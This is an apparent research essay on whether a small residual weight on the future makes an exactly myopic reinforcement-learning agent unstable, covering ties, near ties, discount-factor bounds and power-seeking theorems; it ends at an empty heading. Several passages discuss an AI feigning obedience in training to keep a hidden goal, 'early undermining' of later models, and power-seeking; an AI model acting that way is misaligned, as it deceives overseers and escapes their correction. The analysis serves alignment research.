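# Whether a tiny residual weight on the future makes an exactly myopic agent unstable

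## What an exactly myopic agent is and why a small weight might matter

An exactly myopic agent chooses its actions based only on the payoff of the present step or episode and puts zero weight on everything later. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training makes actions followed by high reward more likely. Myopic agents interest AI safety researchers because an agent with no stake in the future seems to have no motive to scheme for it. But training is noisy, so an agent meant to put exactly zero weight on the future may end up with a very small weight instead, and it is not obvious how much of the safety benefit would remain.

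Many tasks divide into episodes, stretches of activity with a definite end, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. Other tasks run on without a natural end, and then the sum of all future rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. The agent's total, called the return, is then

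G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts for about 5.9. At γ = 0.01 it counts for a billionth. At γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes, and lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2020) use the standard word for an agent of this kind: "myopic".

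Writers on safety more often define a myopic agent as one that ignores everything after the current episode than as one that ignores everything after the current step. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a survey of ways training might accidentally produce far-sighted agents, uses the running example of an AI that collects stamps and is rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day. The myopic version may plan across the whole day, but it gives no weight to tomorrow's stamps.

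Where an episode ends depends on what "episode" means. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings in *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023). The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that developers have chosen to call an episode. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training directly pushes the model to care about results. The two can differ. A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a developer might call each prediction an episode. But the developer would be wrong to assume that nothing pushes the model to look further ahead, because training also rewards internal computation that helps with later tokens.

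Setting γ to zero in the learning algorithm fixes only what the algorithm rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, 2021) calls this myopic training and distinguishes it from myopic cognition, which concerns what the trained agent is trying to get. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition, according to the paper, but does not guarantee it. The residual weight, ε, is the small positive weight on the future that remains in a trained agent that should have had none. It could be a discount factor slightly above zero, in which case the weight shrinks with each further step of delay. It could also be a separate long-term goal, given a small weight alongside the short-term one, in which case the year 2100 might count for as much as next week.

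### Why people want the weight to be zero

Suppose an AI system has picked up a goal that its developers would not endorse. If it pursues that goal openly during training, training will probably correct it. It could instead behave as the developers wish, keep its goal intact, and act on it once nobody can interfere. Deceiving an overseer in this way usually means giving up something now for something later. For example, imagine that the stamp collector in *Non-myopia stories* secretly wants only blue stamps. If it collects every colour to look obedient, it gets fewer blue stamps today. That sacrifice makes sense only if it cares about the blue stamps it could gather after training ends, so a collector that puts zero weight on that period has no reason to make it.

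Hubinger later based a plan for building safe AI on this idea in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). The plan's first step is to describe a simple, natural class of agents that could do all the work people want from advanced AI and would never act deceptively. His best guess for the class was myopic agents. Such an agent could still reason about events decades away to work out what a trusted human planner would write next, but it would care only about matching what the planner would write. Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, sought a similar property through physical confinement. Their AI maximises reward one episode at a time in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. They argue that in the limit such a system is indifferent to gaining power in the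 outside world.

But even a tiny weight ε on the future removes this indifference. If outside power has any future value to the agent, the agent prefers more of it to less whenever both options give the same immediate reward.

### The button

Xu and Hubinger give a toy example in which an agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next, and refraining gives 0 in both. Refraining stands in for deception because the agent passes up a gain now for the sake of a later episode, so the researchers hope to build an agent that reliably presses.

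If the agent also puts a weight ε on the next episode, it values pressing at 1 − 10ε and refraining at 0, so it presses only if ε is below 0.1. An agent with a weight of 0.01 values pressing at 0.9 and presses every time, as an agent with zero weight would. With these payoffs, then, any positive weight below 0.1 leads to the same behavior as a weight of zero.

The payoffs have to change to produce a knife-edge. If the reward for pressing is cut from 1 to 0 and the later loss stays at 10, the exactly myopic agent is indifferent, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. Every agent with a positive weight refrains, even if that weight is one in a trillion. If the reward instead stays at 1 and the later loss rises to 10 million, there is still a range of harmless weights, but it ends at one in ten million.

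### Three claims in one objection

The objection to exact myopia combines three claims, which need separate evidence:

1. Training will not land on exactly zero, so some residual weight will remain (the training claim).
2. When the available actions tie on present payoff, any positive weight decides between them (the tie claim).
3. When the future stakes are large enough, any positive weight wins even against a clear present advantage (the stakes claim).

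The training claim is an empirical one about machine learning. The tie and stakes claims are closer to arithmetic, although how often an agent meets ties or enormous stakes is also an empirical question. If training does bring the weight on the future to exactly zero, the tie and stakes claims don't apply. If it leaves a small weight, but ties and huge stakes are rare, the agent mostly behaves as it does with the original button.

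This argument seems to have no canonical version. The closest is Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation about AI systems whose goal is whatever training selects for, such as reward on the current episode. *Fitness-Seekers* describes pure versions of these motives, warns that real ones will be impure, and considers what happens if a mostly short-sighted system "also places small weight on ambitious long-term goals". This is the training claim, but the essay presents it as an expectation and gives no measurement to support it.

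Carlsmith argues that if a model is rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, the goal of maximising coins over all time may serve it just as well as the goal of maximising them for ten minutes. Training is not sensitive to anything that happens after the ten minutes, so it never directly punishes a model for caring about it. A long-term goal that does slightly worse could also survive, because training does not optimise perfectly. *Non-myopia stories* adds that long-term goals may be simpler, since they need no end date. Both arguments concern fully long-term goals, but they should also apply to a small weight on the future. On the original button, agents with weights of 0 and 0.01 press equally often and earn equal reward in each episode, so a training process that scores only behaviour gives neither an advantage. This suggests that training need not produce a weight of exactly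 zero, but it does not show that training will fail to do so.

The training claim is harder to assess under Hubinger's picture of myopia, in which an agent's objective refers only to its own next action and has no term for the later state of the world. Noise can move a weight away from zero, but it is less clear that it can add a missing term to an objective. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, a commenter called TekhneMakre replied that such agents are very unnatural. To imitate a far-sighted planner, a system has to reason about distant consequences, and TekhneMakre thinks a program that does this is very close to programs that pursue those consequences for their own sake. The disagreement is about what the space of trainable programs looks like, and neither had data on it.

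For the tie claim, Redwood Research again comes closest with its discussion of "early undermining", which means subversive acts by an AI system that pay off only when developers deploy later models. Some of these acts may sacrifice almost no reward now and carry little risk of detection. The short-sighted part of the system might be too myopic to mind getting caught much later, so it would not resist them. These are near ties rather than exact ones, so a weight on the future could still be too small to matter. The example does suggest that myopia can remove a deterrent to subversion as well as a motive for it.

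The stakes claim has the least published support. Xu and Hubinger reason similarly about what a deceptive agent might hope to gain, including deployment, for which they judge the probability small and the expected benefit vast. They were writing about agents with no weight on the future, but multiplying a tiny number by a huge one works the same way when the tiny number is ε. Redwood Research, by contrast, considers a test in which developers truthfully offer a system a large immediate reward for doing something that will expose it as misaligned. The system would hold back only if a small long-term motive outweighed that reward, which Redwood thinks is unlikely. Redwood therefore assumes, at least in this case, that the future stakes are not large enough to make up for a small weight, even though its essay gives the training and tie claims their strongest support.

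The usual replies do not all address the same claim. Limiting how much the future can add to the agent's utility weakens the stakes claim. Ranking the present strictly above the future defeats that claim entirely, but by design it lets future considerations decide every exact tie in the present.

### Whether zero is stable and whether zero is enough

All three claims bear on whether zero weight on the future is stable, meaning whether a very nearly myopic agent behaves like an exactly myopic one. A separate question is whether zero weight is enough to make an agent reliably press the button.

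Xu and Hubinger give two reasons why an exactly myopic agent might not press the button. The first is superrationality, which means assuming that others who reason as you do will make the same choice. Suppose the agent in each episode expects its predecessor to have reasoned just as it does. If it presses, it infers that its predecessor also pressed, so it gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If it refrains, it infers that its predecessor refrained too, and it gets 0. Refraining therefore leaves it 9 better off within the present episode, which can persuade even an agent that cares only about that episode. The second reason is anthropic uncertainty, meaning the agent doesn't know which time step it is in. Suppose instead that pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after time step 1000. An agent that gives probability p to being one of those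 later agents values pressing at 1 − 10p, so it refrains once p exceeds 0.1. This is the same calculation as before with p in place of ε, although this agent cares only about its own time step. An AI system unsure whether it is still in training or already deployed could reason the same way and behave deceptively in both.

How worrying these cases are depends partly on the agent's decision theory. An agent that counts only what its own action causes will not treat pressing as evidence about its predecessor, and Hubinger expected that some variant of causal decision theory would deal with the superrational case. *Non-myopia stories* points out that myopic training works against such bargains wherever they reduce short-term reward, but only while training continues. However, something like the superrational pattern can appear without any reasoning. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional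 Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested simple learners with γ = 0 in a dilemma much like the button. Some settled on the far-sighted action, apparently because an agent's previous action usually matched its present one, so cooperating tended to coincide with the benefit of having cooperated before.

An agent that puts zero weight on the future can also serve it for ordinary reasons. Someone might offer the stamp collector stamps today if it makes sure a payment goes through tomorrow. Its goal might also be the wrong one. Xu and Hubinger note that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button. Reducing ε to zero would not change any of these cases, because none of them depends on ε.

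## A single decision: clear winners, ties and near ties

Whether a small weight on the future changes an agent's choice depends mostly on how far apart the options are today. A single decision is enough to show this. Suppose the agent chooses from a list of actions, that action a has present payoff P(a) and future value F(a), and that the agent takes the action with the highest score

S(a) = P(a) + εF(a).

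Exact myopia is the case ε = 0. Suppose no two available actions differ in future value by more than B.

### A clear winner

Suppose one action beats all the others on present payoff by at least Δ. Switching to another action then costs the agent at least Δ now. The switch adds at most B to future value, which adds at most εB to the score. So switching cannot pay if εB is smaller than Δ, or in other words if

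ε < Δ/B.

Below this threshold the agent acts just as an exactly myopic agent would. For the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*, Δ is 1 and B is 10, so the threshold is 0.1. If several actions tie as best for the present, the same argument works with Δ as the gap between them and the next-best action. The agent then still takes one of the tied actions, though the weight may affect which one.

With a clear winner, then, zero is not a knife-edge. It sits inside an interval of weights, running from −Δ/B to Δ/B, that all lead to the same action. (If nothing limits the stakes, B is infinite and the interval shrinks to a point.)

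The same effect occurs in linear programs, which maximise a linear quantity over a region with flat sides and corners. Adding a small second term to the objective often leaves the solution unchanged. Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues (2025), in *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs*, study how small the second term has to be, and one bound they discuss has the same form as Δ/B, with a gap divided by a measure of the region's size. They also point out that nobody can determine the exact threshold without first solving the original problem. A designer who wants to certify that some ε is small enough has the same difficulty, because they need to know by how much the best present action beats the alternatives.

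The gap also tends to shrink as decisions get more complicated. Friedlander and colleagues consider a random linear objective over an n-dimensional cube, where finding the best solution means making n separate yes-or-no choices. The expected gap between the best and second-best solutions is proportional to 1/n. An agent that chooses among whole plans with a thousand details will usually be nearly indifferent about some detail. A tiny weight on the future might change that detail without changing the other 999.

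How often a given weight matters therefore depends on how often small gaps occur. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) proves that if the error in each of an agent's scores is at most Λ, the agent can pick a worse action only where the gap is 2Λ or less, and it loses at most 2Λ. If we measure future values from the midpoint of their range, the residual term εF(a) acts as an error of at most εB/2 in each score. So the agent picks an action other than the best present one only where the gap is at most εB, and it gives up at most εB of present payoff.

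Kolomeytsev also treats exact ties separately from small positive gaps. Suppose that a share τ of all situations are exact ties, and that positive gaps no larger than u make up at most a share Cuᵅ, where C and α describe how thickly small gaps are spread. The weight can then change the agent's action in at most a share

τ + C(εB)ᵅ

of situations. If α is positive, the second part vanishes as ε goes to zero. The first part does not depend on ε at all, so making the agent more nearly myopic does nothing about ties.

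### Exact ties

Suppose the stamp collector from the previous section can buy from either of two dealers. Both will sell it 40 stamps today, but the second will also put it on a mailing list that brings 1,000 more stamps next year. The scores are 40 for the first dealer and 40 + 1,000ε for the second.

At ε = 0 the two dealers score equally, so maximising the score does not determine which one the collector chooses. The collector goes to the second dealer at every positive ε and to the first at every negative ε. The size of the weight makes no difference, as with the button once its reward is cut to zero. Neither does the size of the stakes, since a mailing list that brought one extra stamp would have the same effect. The collector's behaviour jumps at zero, but its present payoff is 40 on both sides, so counting today's stamps would not reveal the change.

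As ε shrinks, the agent keeps using the future to choose among tied actions rather than drifting towards a neutral rule. González-Sanz and Nutz (2024), in *Quantitative Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs*, analyse linear programs with a second term that favours solutions close to the origin. As the weight on that term falls, the solution reaches the tied optimum closest to the origin while the weight is still positive. Similarly, ever more myopic versions of the collector approach an agent that puts the present first and uses the future to break ties. An exactly myopic agent behaves like that only if someone gives it that tie-breaking rule.

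If training noise were centred on zero, about half of the resulting agents would have a small negative weight on the future. At a tie, such an agent takes the action whose future scores lowest on F, and it gives up no immediate reward by doing so. It might avoid power if F measures power in the outside world, but it would do damage if F measures something people also value.

The tie case came up in a discussion on the forum LessWrong about AI systems with very short time horizons. In *Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, EulersApprentice suggested building early prototypes for which the value of a result halves over a very short delay, perhaps a second. Such a system might be able to start taking over the world with a ten-minute phone call, but it would not bother, because the paperclips it wants would arrive half a year later. A commenter replied that the system will start the long plan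 anyway if it gives up literally nothing by doing so. This is correct because, with a half-life of one second, the weight on something half a year away is about 2 to the power of minus 15.8 million, which is still more than zero. To make the phone call, the system would have to give up ten minutes it could spend making paperclips. A system that can send an email while its machines keep running may give up nothing.

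Actions tie exactly when they differ only in features that don't affect the present payoff. For example, if a grader gives only pass or fail, all passing answers tie. An agent that has almost fully met its present goal may also find that most of its options are nearly tied. If payoffs were instead random real numbers, there would be essentially no exact ties. In the random linear programs of Friedlander and colleagues, the best solution is unique with probability 1.

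Computers also create ties by rounding. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran language models twice on the same prompts, using two different 16-bit number formats and always choosing the token with the highest score. With a small model called TinyLlama, 59 of 100 answers to maths problems differed between the two formats. In 30 of those 59 cases, the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores in one of the formats at the step where the answers first differed. Changing one token often changed the rest of the answer, and 24 of the 59 pairs had different lengths.

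These scores are not payoffs, and rounding is not concern for the future. Still, the experiment shows that a disturbance with no effect at most steps can decide a tie, and that a lot of text can depend on the result. When a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote programs, the two formats produced identical text on only 26.2% of problems, but the programs passed or failed alike on 97.6%. Most of those ties were between options that did the same job. I think this is only weak reassurance about a residual weight, though, because rounding errors are unrelated to consequences, whereas a weight on the future favours the action with higher future value at every tie where the actions differ in it.

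### Near ties

Now suppose the agent sets a dial x that can take any value. Its present payoff is −x²/2, which is highest at x = 0, and each unit of x adds 100 to future value. With ε = 0.001 the agent maximises

−x²/2 + 0.001 · 100 · x = −x²/2 + 0.1x.

The slope of this expression is −x + 0.1, so the best setting is x = 0.1. Compared with x = 0, the agent loses 0.1²/2 = 0.005 in present payoff and gains 100 · 0.1 = 10 in future value. It gains 2,000 units of future value for each unit of present payoff it gives up, although its weight on the future is only a thousandth.

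The agent gains so much later for so small a loss now because the present payoff is flat at its peak. A very small step away from x = 0 barely lowers the present payoff, while future value rises at its full rate from the start. If each unit of x adds g to future value, the agent moves to x = εg, loses ε²g²/2 now and gains εg² later. The loss is second-order in ε and the gain is first-order, so dividing ε by 10 divides the loss by 100 but the gain by only 10. With g = 100 and ε = 0.000001, the agent still gains 0.01 later and loses five billionths now.

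This example has no safe threshold, because the agent has a continuum of actions. Some alternative is always arbitrarily close to the best one, so Δ is effectively zero. But the dial moves in proportion to ε, without a jump, so an agent with a small enough weight behaves almost like an exactly myopic one. How far the dial moves also depends on how flat the peak is. If the present payoff is −0.01x²/2, the same weight of 0.001 moves the dial to x = 10, which lowers the present payoff by 0.5 and raises the future payoff by 1,000. If the present payoff is completely flat, every setting ties and the agent turns the dial as far as it will go.

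A sharp peak in the present payoff restores the threshold. If that payoff is −|x|, moving the dial away from zero lowers it by one unit per unit of x from the very first step, and the agent stays at zero for any ε below 0.01. This works only if the future value is not infinitely steep. Friedlander and colleagues give a counterexample in which the second term is entropy, a measure of how evenly a solution spreads its weight over the options. Any positive weight on entropy, however small, moves the solution away from a corner. Entropy varies only within a finite range, so B is finite, but its slope becomes infinite at the corners, so a small enough step away from a corner always raises the total. For decisions with a continuum of options, a limit on the stakes is therefore not enough to guarantee a safe weight.

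Real agents' estimates also contain noise, which can be much larger than a tiny weighted future term. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, describe an agent that can keep eating cake, which is pleasant now and harmful later. When the values of eating and abstaining are close together, an equally small error can make the agent eat cake every time. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single training update changed the top-ranked action in about 10% of states for a standard agent learning Atari games. The figure was still about 5% late in training, when performance had stopped improving. A learning method that widens the gaps between action values substantially reduced these changes, which suggests that small gaps are part of the cause.

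Noise may settle most near ties, with a very small ε rarely affecting the choice. I think this weakens the objection for any one decision but not for a long run of them, because the residual weight always favors the better future, while noise has no consistent direction. If the typical noise in comparing two actions is 100 times the weighted difference in future value, the agent picks the better future about 50.4% of the time. This bias is too small to notice in one choice but adds up over a million. Widening the gaps between action values does not help much. The methods of Bellemare and colleagues lower the values of inferior actions while keeping the best action best. If the agent values the future, its ranking of actions already reflects that, so the method preserves the preference that the designer wanted to remove.

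### Rules for breaking ties

The simplest rule for an exactly myopic agent that faces a tie is to choose at random. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a proposal for how a myopic agent should reason, includes a test problem whose last step gives no reward whatever the agent does, and the desired behaviour there is to pick any action at random. Random choice also fits the definition in *The Shutdown Problem*, an essay on keeping agents willing to be switched off. Under that definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would sometimes choose each.

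Random choice has a real advantage over a positive weight. Imagine a harmful plan that takes ten free steps, where at each step the agent has two tied actions and only one of them advances the plan. An agent that flips coins completes the plan once in 1,024 tries. An agent with any positive weight on the plan's outcome completes it every time. (A plan that needs only one free step is less reassuring, since the coin starts it half the time.)

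But equal rewards alone do not teach an agent to choose evenly between tied options, so the rule is an extra design requirement, and training may not produce an agent that follows it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that ordinary reward training drives an agent towards one of several equally good outcomes, because outcomes it already produces more often get larger updates. In a grid world with four equally rewarded regions, an agent trained with a standard method put most of its probability on one. The paper's equation implies this drift only while the tied outcomes earn more than the agent's current average. If every outcome earns exactly the same, only sampling noise moves the agent.

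With a small positive ε, the agent no longer breaks ties at random, because the scores are no longer equal. Its choice can stay nearly random, however, if training penalises it for departing from a starting policy. Many training methods combine rewards with such a penalty, whose strength is β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each action by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose two actions tie on present payoff, start with equal probability, and differ by 10 in future value. If ε is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the action with the better future are exp(0.01/0.1), or about 1.1 to 1, so the agent chooses it 52.5% of the time.

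Soft random choice replaces the jump with a continuous change, but that change can be steep. With stakes of 10,000 instead of 10, the odds are e¹⁰⁰ to 1, and the agent is practically certain to choose the better future. Lowering β has a similar effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting policy. So under soft random choice, a residual weight has little effect only while ε times the stakes is small compared with β. Soft random choice also has a drawback even at ε = 0, because the agent sometimes takes actions that are worse for the present.

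A fixed default is another option: the designer writes a list of actions, perhaps with "do nothing" at the top, and the agent takes the first one on the list that ties for best. This adds an ordering that has nothing to do with payoffs, and someone has to make sure that the actions near the top are safe. Applied strictly, it fails at any positive ε for the same reason as the coin. The repair is to add a tolerance t, so that the agent takes the first action on the list whose score is within t of the best. Actions that tie on present payoff differ in score by at most εB, and actions worse by Δ or more fall behind by at least Δ − εB. With t set to Δ/2, the agent makes the same choice as an exactly myopic one with the same list whenever

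ε < Δ/(2B).

This restores a safe interval around zero even at exact ties. The collector's stamps come in whole numbers, so Δ is at least 1 and a tolerance of half a stamp gives up no stamps today. The tolerance also helps with the dial, where x = 0.1 beats x = 0 by only 0.005 in total score. An agent with x = 0 at the top of its list and a tolerance of 0.01 keeps the dial at 0.

The tolerance has to be larger than the disturbance, however. Du and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on their language models, rounding close scores into bins 0.001 wide and taking the lowest-numbered token in the top bin. The share of matching answers stayed at exactly 41%. Switching formats typically moved each score by about 0.026, many times the width of a bin, so the rounding could not make the two runs agree. A tolerance also moves the instability from exact ties to cases where an action trails the best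 by almost exactly t, and a tiny change in score still matters there. That is probably an improvement when exact ties have structural causes and gaps of exactly t would be a coincidence.

The third rule tells the agent to take whichever tied action has the least effect on the world. This rule requires much more design work than a coin or a list, because someone has to define what counts as an effect and the baseline for measuring it. As a strict tie-breaker, it also fails at any positive ε. It can still work as a penalty in the score, P(a) + εF(a) − κI(a), where I(a) measures the action's effect and κ is the weight on it. When two actions tie on present value, the agent then rejects the one with more future value as long as κ times its extra effect exceeds ε times its extra future value. However, the agent also passes up present gains too small to outweigh the penalty.

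Whether a penalty can hold the dial at exactly zero also depends on its form. A smooth penalty of κx²/2 reduces the setting from 0.1 to 0.1/(1 + κ), so some movement remains however large κ is. A penalty of κ|x| holds the dial at exactly zero once κ reaches 0.1, because its slope is κ for even the smallest movement away from zero.

Using this rule in a myopic agent has a more basic problem. A takeover that begins with one email has very little effect today, so a measure that covers only the present episode will barely register the email. A measure that also covers later effects can detect the plan, but then the designers have deliberately made the agent give weight to what happens after the episode.

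## Many steps: what theorems say about discount factors close to zero

When an agent acts repeatedly, each action also affects which options it will have later. The standard model is the finite Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and a finite number of actions in each state. Each action in each state has a reward and a probability of leading to each possible next state, and these don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected return from every state. In most of this section, the residual weight is the discount factor.

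### Why nothing changes just above zero

Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving the equations together gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For example, a policy that alternates forever between rewards of 3 and 5, starting with the 3, has value (3 + 5γ)/(1 − γ²).

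The difference in value between two policies is then also a ratio of polynomials. Its numerator is either zero for every γ or zero at finitely many points, so the difference changes sign finitely often. A finite process has finitely many policies (10 states with 3 actions each give 59,049), so the ranking of policies can change at only finitely many values of γ. Between 0 and the smallest positive one, the set of optimal policies stays the same. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) outlines this argument, and Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, prove that the discount factors from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many such intervals.

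The argument does not cover γ = 0, because two policies can have equal value there and different values everywhere just above it. Feinberg and He call zero a regular point if the optimal policies at zero are the same as those just above it. Even when they differ, every policy that is optimal just above zero is also optimal at zero. A small enough γ therefore never makes the agent give up immediate reward, and can only rule out some of the policies that were tied at zero.

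The best achievable value does not jump as γ changes, even where the set of optimal policies does. Feinberg and He (2026) show in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that this value changes at a limited rate as long as γ stays away from 1. With rewards between 0 and 100, the bound in their earlier paper implies that raising γ from 0 to 0.01 changes the value of any state by at most about 1.02. As with the two stamp dealers, behaviour can change while the score barely does.

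### First reward first

When the discount factor γ is just above zero, the agent maximises the first reward, then uses the second reward to choose among ties, then the third, and so on. This follows from the form of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If two policies differ in r₀, a small enough γ makes the later terms too small to change which policy is better. If they tie on r₀, we can drop that term and divide the rest by γ, and the same reasoning applies to r₁.

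Feinberg and He use this to eliminate policies in rounds. From all policies, they first keep those with the highest expected first reward from every state. Among these, they keep the ones with the highest expected second reward, and they continue until no further round removes anything. With m states, m rounds are enough, because two policies that agree on their first m expected rewards from every state agree on all later ones. The result is a lexical ordering that arises here because γ is small, not because someone designed it.

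One of their examples uses all m rounds. It has a chain of m states, and only the last gives a reward, which is 1 at every step. An agent in the first state can stay there forever or walk down the chain to the last. The two choices tie at γ = 0, but an ideal agent walks at any positive γ. It does so even with 100 states and γ = 0.01, when the walk is worth only about 10⁻¹⁹⁸.

A real computer might not detect this difference. If both choices also paid 1 today, a program that stores about 16 significant digits would round the two totals to the same number, and the tie would remain. The theorem assumes an agent that calculates exactly, so it probably overstates how distant a reward can be and still affect the choice in practice when γ is tiny. Rounding hides only distant rewards, though. If the chain has three states, the walk is worth about 0.0001, which is far too large to be lost to rounding.

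### A safe range for γ

The sieve shows that a safe interval exists but not how long it is. To find a length, suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R. Let Δ be the smallest gap, across all states, between a state's best present reward and the next one strictly below it.

An agent that takes a worse action for the present loses at least Δ now. From the next step on it can gain at most R per step, and the value of that stream today is

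γR + γ²R + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ).

The worse action cannot pay if this is less than Δ. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

γ < Δ/(Δ + R).

This is the same threshold as for a single decision, with γ as the weight and R/(1 − γ) as the largest possible stakes. If Δ = 1 and R = 100, the agent always makes the choice that is best for the present as long as γ is below 1/101, or about 0.0099. At γ = 0.009, the whole future can add at most about 0.91, which is too little to make up for an immediate loss of 1.

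This bound cannot be improved without more information about the process. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and 0 at every later step, while another gives 0 now and 100 at every later step. The agent is indifferent at exactly γ = 1/101. Feinberg and He derive the same bound, with R as the difference between the highest and lowest reward, and give an example with rewards of 1 and −1 in which the agent switches actions exactly at the bound, γ = 0.5.

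This is a fairly strong answer to the claim that large enough future stakes always outweigh present ones. Below the bound, even an endless stream of the largest possible reward cannot make up for the smallest present gap. But this depends on the weight being a discount factor, so that each later reward counts for less. If the agent instead added ε times the plain sum of its next million rewards, the future could contribute up to 100 million times ε, and the safe range would end at one in 100 million instead of 1/101.

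The bound also guarantees only that the agent won't sacrifice present reward. Suppose two actions tie today. The first pays 50 tomorrow and nothing afterwards, and the second pays 49.9 tomorrow and 100 at every step after that. The sieve selects the first, because it is better by 0.1 in the second round. But the agent chooses the first only if γ is below 0.1/100.1, or 1/1001. At γ = 0.005 it still gives up nothing today, but it chooses the second action, giving up 0.1 tomorrow for larger rewards later. To guarantee the full ordering, Δ has to be the smallest gap in any round of the sieve. Later rounds compare expected rewards, so these gaps can be tiny if two actions differ only slightly in the probability of reaching some state.

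### When the interval vanishes

Finiteness matters in this argument because it guarantees a largest reward and a smallest gap. An infinite process can lack either.

Suppose a process has states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and state n offers a reward of either 1 now or n at the next step. The agent takes the delayed reward whenever γn is greater than 1. At γ = 0.01 it rejects the myopic choice in every state after the hundredth, and at γ = 0.000001 in every state after the millionth. No single interval is safe for every state, although each state has its own. This also holds with bounded rewards if the present gap in state n is 1/n and the rejected action leads to a reward of 1 at the next step. An infinite process with bounded rewards and a smallest positive gap still has a safe interval, because the derivation of Δ/(Δ + R) does not depend on the number of states.

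In a very large finite process, the safe interval may be too short to be useful. Suppose there are a million states, each with a present gap drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. The smallest gap will average about 0.0001, so with R = 100 the bound falls to about one in a million. But even at γ = 0.001, a thousand times the bound, the future can outweigh only gaps below about 0.1, which occur in roughly one state in a thousand. How much this matters depends on which states those are and how often the agent visits them.

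### Power-seeking at small discount factors

These theorems take the rewards as given. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study what optimal agents tend to do when the rewards are random. They define a state's power as the best value an agent could achieve from that state, averaged over random reward functions, with the state's own reward left out and the result rescaled.

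For environments without chance, they first give an exact condition for the optimal action to change with the discount factor γ under at least one reward function. Roughly, one of the possible next states must lead to a state that another does not, and the agent must be unable to go there directly. The full condition also covers some cases in which the agent can go there directly. Almost any realistic environment would meet the condition.

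One of their examples also shows that no interval of discount factors just above zero leaves the agent's choice unchanged for every reward function. An agent can go to a state that pays c at every step, or take a path one step longer to a state that pays 1 at every step. It takes the longer path once γ exceeds c. Since c can be arbitrarily small, the switch can happen arbitrarily close to γ = 0.

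These papers attach rewards to states, and the agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does, so every policy ties at exactly γ = 0. They therefore define the zero case as the limit of small positive discount factors. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that optimal policies in this limit are greedy, meaning that they maximise the expected reward of the next state. But not every greedy policy is optimal in the limit, because later rewards break ties between them. The agent that these papers label γ = 0 is therefore not exactly myopic, since it puts the near future first but still uses later rewards to break ties.

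Turner also proves that a small discount factor does not by itself rule out any pattern of behaviour. If a set of policies is optimal for some reward function at some discount factor, another reward function makes the same set optimal in the limit as the discount factor approaches zero. When the original discount factor is between 0 and 1, the main step is to use the far-sighted agent's value function as the new reward. A stamp collector rewarded today for its long-run stamp prospects behaves like one that cares about all its future stamps. A safe range for γ therefore constrains behaviour only once the reward function is fixed.

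Turner and colleagues prove that power and the probability that a given action is optimal both vary continuously with γ down to zero. In one of their examples, a first action leads to a state where the agent stays forever, and a second leads to a choice between two such states. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first action is optimal with probability (3 − γ)/6 and the second with probability (3 + γ)/6. The second action is therefore optimal about two-thirds of the time near γ = 1 and 50.17% of the time at γ = 0.01. As γ approaches zero, both probabilities approach 50%.

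The fork illustrates a more general theorem. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, an action that leaves strictly more options, in a technical sense, is optimal more often than the alternative. At γ = 0, the theorem guarantees only that it is optimal at least as often. A stronger result about long-term options holds only near γ = 1. For example, if an agent can settle in a shutdown state or in any of ten others, then near γ = 1 it avoids shutdown for ten out of eleven random reward functions. Avoiding shutdown is still more common in this example at every positive γ, but the 10/11 figure does not hold when γ is small. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which, at γ = 0.12, the option with less power is more likely to be optimal.

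Averaged over reward functions, the incentive to seek power fades smoothly as γ falls, which is some evidence against an abrupt change at zero. But each agent may still switch abruptly at its own value of γ, and the average is smooth because different reward functions switch at different values. The average also leaves out exact ties, because the rewards are drawn at random from a continuous range.

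### Changing the environment instead

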